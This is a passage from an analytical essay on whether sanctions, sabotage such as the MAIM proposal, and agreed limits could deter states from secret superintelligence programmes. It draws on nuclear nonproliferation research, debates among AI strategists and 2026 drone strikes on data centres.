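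This is the most encouraging of the four cases, but also the least like a secret state AI programme. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists in other countries could detect it without China's permission. The nearest equivalents for AI are electricity use and waste heat, which don't reliably show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. In addition, the offenders were private companies breaking Chinese law to make cheap foam, so Beijing could stop them without giving up anything it valued.

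## Deterring state programmes with sanctions and sabotage

Inspectors can catch a state that cheats, but they can't make it stop. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb 14 years after inspectors found the first evidence that it was cheating. Other governments can also threaten a dangerous programme, whether or not a treaty bans the programme.

Sanctions are mostly *deterrence by punishment*, which means threatening to make a programme painful even if it succeeds, for example by cutting off the country's trade. Sabotage is mostly *deterrence by denial*, which means threatening to make the programme fail, so that starting it looks like a waste of money.

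### When a threat is enough

Suppose a state would gain G from finishing a powerful AI system and would lose L if rivals stopped it, where L covers the money already spent and any punishment. If p is the chance that rivals stop the project, the threat deters the state when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

pL > (1 − p)G.

To stop a project, rivals have to detect it in time, be willing to act and then succeed. If the chances of these three steps are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, then p is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. The state would still have a 79% chance of finishing, so the threat deters it only if it would lose almost four times as much by being stopped as it would gain by succeeding. The table shows what happens if one of the three becomes certain.

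| Change | Chance of being stopped | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 3.8 |
| Rivals always detect the project | 35% | 1.9 |
| Rivals are always willing to act | 42% | 1.4 |
| Their attacks always succeed | 30% | 2.3 |

Willingness matters most here because it is the smallest of the three numbers. A government that already has good spies and good weapons gains more from convincing its rival that it would use them than from improving them.

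Denial alone needs a much higher chance of success to deter a state. If rivals destroy a project but impose no other penalty, the state loses only what it spent. If it expected to gain ten times that amount, p, the chance that rivals destroy the project, would have to exceed 91%. Rivals can try more than once, and ten independent attempts with a 21% chance each would raise p to about that level. But the attempts probably aren't independent. If there is an even chance that rivals will never be willing to act, no number of opportunities can raise p above 50%.

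Leaders act on their own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If they put the three chances at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, they expect a 65% chance of being stopped, and a loss of just over half the gain is enough to deter them. A weak threat can therefore work if its target overestimates it. It can also backfire, because a frightened government may hide its project instead of dropping it. A sincere threat fails if the target thinks it is a bluff.

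### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

The best evidence on punishment comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, combined global statistics from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing penalties into law. Since then, Miller found, sanctions have failed to halt nuclear programmes already under way, but the threat of them has stopped other countries from starting.

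The successes of sanctions are easy to miss because the threat alone can deter a country from starting a weapons programme. Suppose 20 countries want a bomb, and the threat of US sanctions deters the 15 that depend heavily on the United States. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the sanctions imposed would give a success rate of one in five, although the policy had stopped 16 of the 20 countries from getting a bomb.

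Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple in the decades after that. South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had already started. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), found that a credible threat can stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. In the condition above, this means its leaders learned that p was higher than they had thought.

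Other things changed in the same period. Countries that sold nuclear technology tightened their export rules in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union discouraged its allies from building bombs. A country under American military protection also has less need of a bomb. Statistics alone can't completely separate the effect of threatened sanctions from these other causes, but Miller's case studies help.

China resembles the countries on which sanctions failed. It has no American protection to lose, its AI industry is already large, and it can retaliate. In 2025 its restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, helped push Washington into a trade truce. China does depend on foreign chip-making machines, but the United States and its allies already withhold the best ones.

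Threats would probably work better on smaller states. The United Arab Emirates, for example, wants American chips for its data centres and relies on American military support. The United States could plausibly deter such a country from starting a secret programme. That would be worthwhile because each additional project adds risk. But sanctions have the least influence over the two countries most likely to build superintelligence first. No other country has the kind of leverage over the United States that the United States has over its allies.

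A threat must also come with a promise that a country which complies will escape the punishment. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that Washington has repeatedly broken this promise. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War but stayed under sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its government. In 2018 the Trump administration left the nuclear agreement with Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying. On ISSF, a forum for security scholars, a review of Miller's later book treats that withdrawal as a sign of how tempted presidents are to drop commitments made by the other party.

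A threat of sanctions is weaker when a country has no assurance that it will avoid them by complying. If it expects an 80% chance of sanctions when it builds a dangerous system and a 60% chance when it doesn't, only the 20-point difference can influence its choice. If American chip controls on China stay in place whatever China does about safety, they can slow China down but give it no reason to refrain from building dangerous systems.

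### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Since sanctions are unlikely to deter a great power, some strategists look to sabotage instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta.

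Proponents of deterring state AI programmes argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the system instead, every country would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think sabotage is fairly easy. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres above ground, which nobody can currently defend against the fastest missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. So they believe the great powers can already disable one another's projects, and that a state which recognises this won't try to seize control of the world through AI, even without a treaty.

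The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

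The proposal describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Espionage, to find out what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which quietly spoils the work.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want states to get better at disrupting AI projects with cyberattacks, so that governments don't have to choose between missile strikes and doing nothing.

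*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they consider threatening and how they might respond, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities. They would also prevent chip smuggling, because threats may not deter a terrorist group or a reckless regime. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules, would help distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. States would also agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

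This last idea conflicts with the need to secure model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their weights from terrorists, but the same protection makes it harder for a rival's spies to see what a project is doing. Inspections could resolve the conflict, because a company could admit agreed inspectors and still keep thieves out.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from the report *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, they point out that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope. Pure denial has this weakness because L in the condition above is small, which means p has to be very high.

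Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a state carries on. The threat might steer the state away from the riskiest methods, or make it spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused all talks and fortified its data centres, other states would at least know its intentions. These benefits would be real, but they would only slow and expose a programme. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that a state faced with such a response would give up, but they offer no case in which this has happened.

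### Seeing what a rival is doing

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that governments can't watch AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much. American officials were surprised in January 2025 when DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost far less than its American competitors. Progress might also come too quickly for a government to respond, or from many laboratories at once. And governments can't tell whether a rival's spy is monitoring their project or stealing it.

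A government might miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud service. Mistaken attacks could be common if real bids are rare. Suppose five out of 100 large projects are secret bids for superintelligence, and analysts recognise 60% of those but wrongly suspect 10% of the rest. They would raise three correct alarms and nine or ten false ones, so about three-quarters of their alarms would be wrong.

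The AI Frontiers article also warns of pressure to strike first. If each side thinks the other is about to attack, each has a reason to attack sooner, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and clearer communication would reduce them. They also say that most forecasts give rivals months or years to react. Governments would indeed be suspicious in any case, but poor information does more harm under a policy of acting on it. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign agency would usually have much less access.

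### Unclear red lines and scattered projects

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would decide that an American project had gone too far. A developer could reach superintelligence through many steps, each too small to justify an attack.

The defenders of MAIM suggest a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a "devastating" cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They did not define the word, and nobody has brought down the power grid.

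Vagueness seems to work in that case because everyone knows roughly what the forbidden act looks like. Automated research is harder to recognise. Anthropic has decided that it meets its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, but people still run the laboratory. The change has been gradual, as Wildeford and Delaney expected, and there is no public sign that any government has treated it as a red line.

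A developer can also make a project harder to stop by dividing it among several sites. If the work could continue at any one of three sites, and an attack on each had an independent 70% chance of success, attackers would disable all three only 34% of the time. In the first example, this would reduce the overall chance of stopping the project from 21% to about 10%. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere.

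Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's frontier projects need billions of dollars of equipment in places that are hard to hide, and that protecting them would slow a developer down. This is a good answer for the next few years, but it will weaken as training becomes more efficient and needs fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage could slow AI but not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would keep arriving. A comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by one of MAIM's authors, suggests that states might agree to keep their computing concentrated. That would help, but it would be an arms-control agreement and would need inspectors.

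### The danger of starting a war

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the victim can make threats too. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI project might decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war. The United States could also fortify its data centres and promise massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

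The ladder makes this trade-off hard to avoid. A government may be quite willing to try covert sabotage, but it is less likely to work than a missile strike, which few leaders would dare to launch against a nuclear power. With detection at 0.6 as before, covert sabotage with a willingness of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.3 has a 14% chance of stopping a project. A missile strike with a willingness of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.9 has a 5% chance. These numbers are invented, but a more destructive option clearly isn't a stronger threat if nobody believes a government would use it.

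Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if defences against hacking improve, states would have only physical attacks left, and a government that wrongly believed a rival was close to superintelligence might fire missiles at a data centre. They also consider whether a long standoff would encourage states to build AI systems meant to defeat their enemies, which might be harder to control. But a race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which is worse. They think deterrence deserves more study, particularly if strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe appears.

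Hendrycks and Khoja argue that trying to dominate the world with superintelligence is the first act of aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as governments understand the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. The self-defence argument could persuade a government that already expects superintelligence to be decisive. But the government under attack would probably see the sabotage as an unprovoked strike on one of its most important industries, and respond on that basis.

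### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In March 2026, a year after the MAIM proposal, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

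Iran's semi-official Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn notes that the American military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. The strikes disrupted banks, payments and delivery apps, but nobody has established whether they affected the military's work. By August, CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) was describing data centres as a weak point that Iran could exploit to cause economic pain.

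In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three Russian data centres owned by Yandex, the country's main search company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that one of them, at Kaluga, used 63 megawatts and that the attack took parts of it offline. The strikes appeared to be aimed at Russia's development of AI, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

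Ukraine then hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo. The attack on the city damaged several apartment buildings and killed one person, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

The strikes support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are easy to damage. Cheap drones were enough to do it, and the damage is hard to repair. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Yandex's supercomputers ran on American chips that Russia will struggle to replace, and The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) adds that Russian AI was already short of chips and electricity. In September, Amazon concluded that it couldn't recover data stored only at two of its damaged sites.

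But damage doesn't necessarily stop a programme. Most of Amazon's affected customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or copies. A developer that keeps copies of its model elsewhere could do the same if it had enough spare chips. The strikes are also weak evidence about frontier AI, since Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders, by one Russian university's estimate.

The two campaigns show even less about states' willingness to attack. The attackers were already at war with their targets or their targets' allies, so they had much less to lose than China or the United States would have in peacetime. Neither campaign set out to enforce a limit on AI, and there is no sign that Russia has abandoned its AI plans. The closest case to successful deterrence is in the Emirates, where a ten-square-mile AI campus that Iran has threatened is now reportedly under review. But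 that is a commercial project whose investors can go elsewhere, while a government that thinks its survival depends on AI might respond by building more sites.

The attacks also went against two of MAIM's stabilising measures. The Sberbank site was in a city. At least two of the Yandex sites handled both AI and everyday cloud services, so Russians lost access to email, payments and maps.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage usually delays them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor delayed one route to a weapon but led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and more determined programme. Delaying an AI programme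 by a few years could be very valuable if other countries used the time to build defences or negotiate, but less so if the next project were hidden.

### What an agreed limit adds

An agreed limit could provide the red line that MAIM lacks. If the United States and China both promised to register every large group of AI chips and to keep training runs below a fixed size, an unregistered data centre would break the agreement whatever its purpose. Neither government would have to guess whether the other was seeking world domination. Each would also know what it could build without provoking an attack, which is the assurance that Miller found missing from American sanctions policy.

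In the first example, inspections might raise the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.8. A clear violation might raise the willingness to act from 0.5 to 0.8, because leaders could justify acting to their allies and public. The chance of stopping the project would then rise from 21% to 45%, and a loss 1.2 times the gain would be enough to deter it. Inspectors could also make false alarms less common. If they caught 80% of real bids and wrongly suspected 1% of other projects, about four in five alarms would be correct, compared with one in four before.

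Hendrycks and colleagues believe that treaties also depend on deterrence. They expect states to abandon any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force, and they think fear of sabotage is the most likely reason for rivals to accept inspections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets numerical limits and backs them with the threat of force.

Governments may not enforce even a clear limit. North Korea broke a treaty whose terms everyone understood, but other governments judged a war too dangerous. An agreed limit would help most if it made early, mild responses easier, such as stopping chip deliveries within days of a refused inspection. It would help less against a nuclear power that had decided to break it openly.

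A limit that only one country adopts can't serve as a red line for a rival that never accepted it. It still has some diplomatic value, because a government that ignores a limit at home can hardly threaten others for exceeding it. Disclosure laws may also help by giving foreign analysts better information about American companies, and so fewer reasons for false alarms, although the laws don't cover state programmes. The incident-reporting channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September would let either side explain an alarming event before the other reacted. The two governments could also discuss in their talks which projects each would consider intolerable, even if they weren't yet ready to limit anything.
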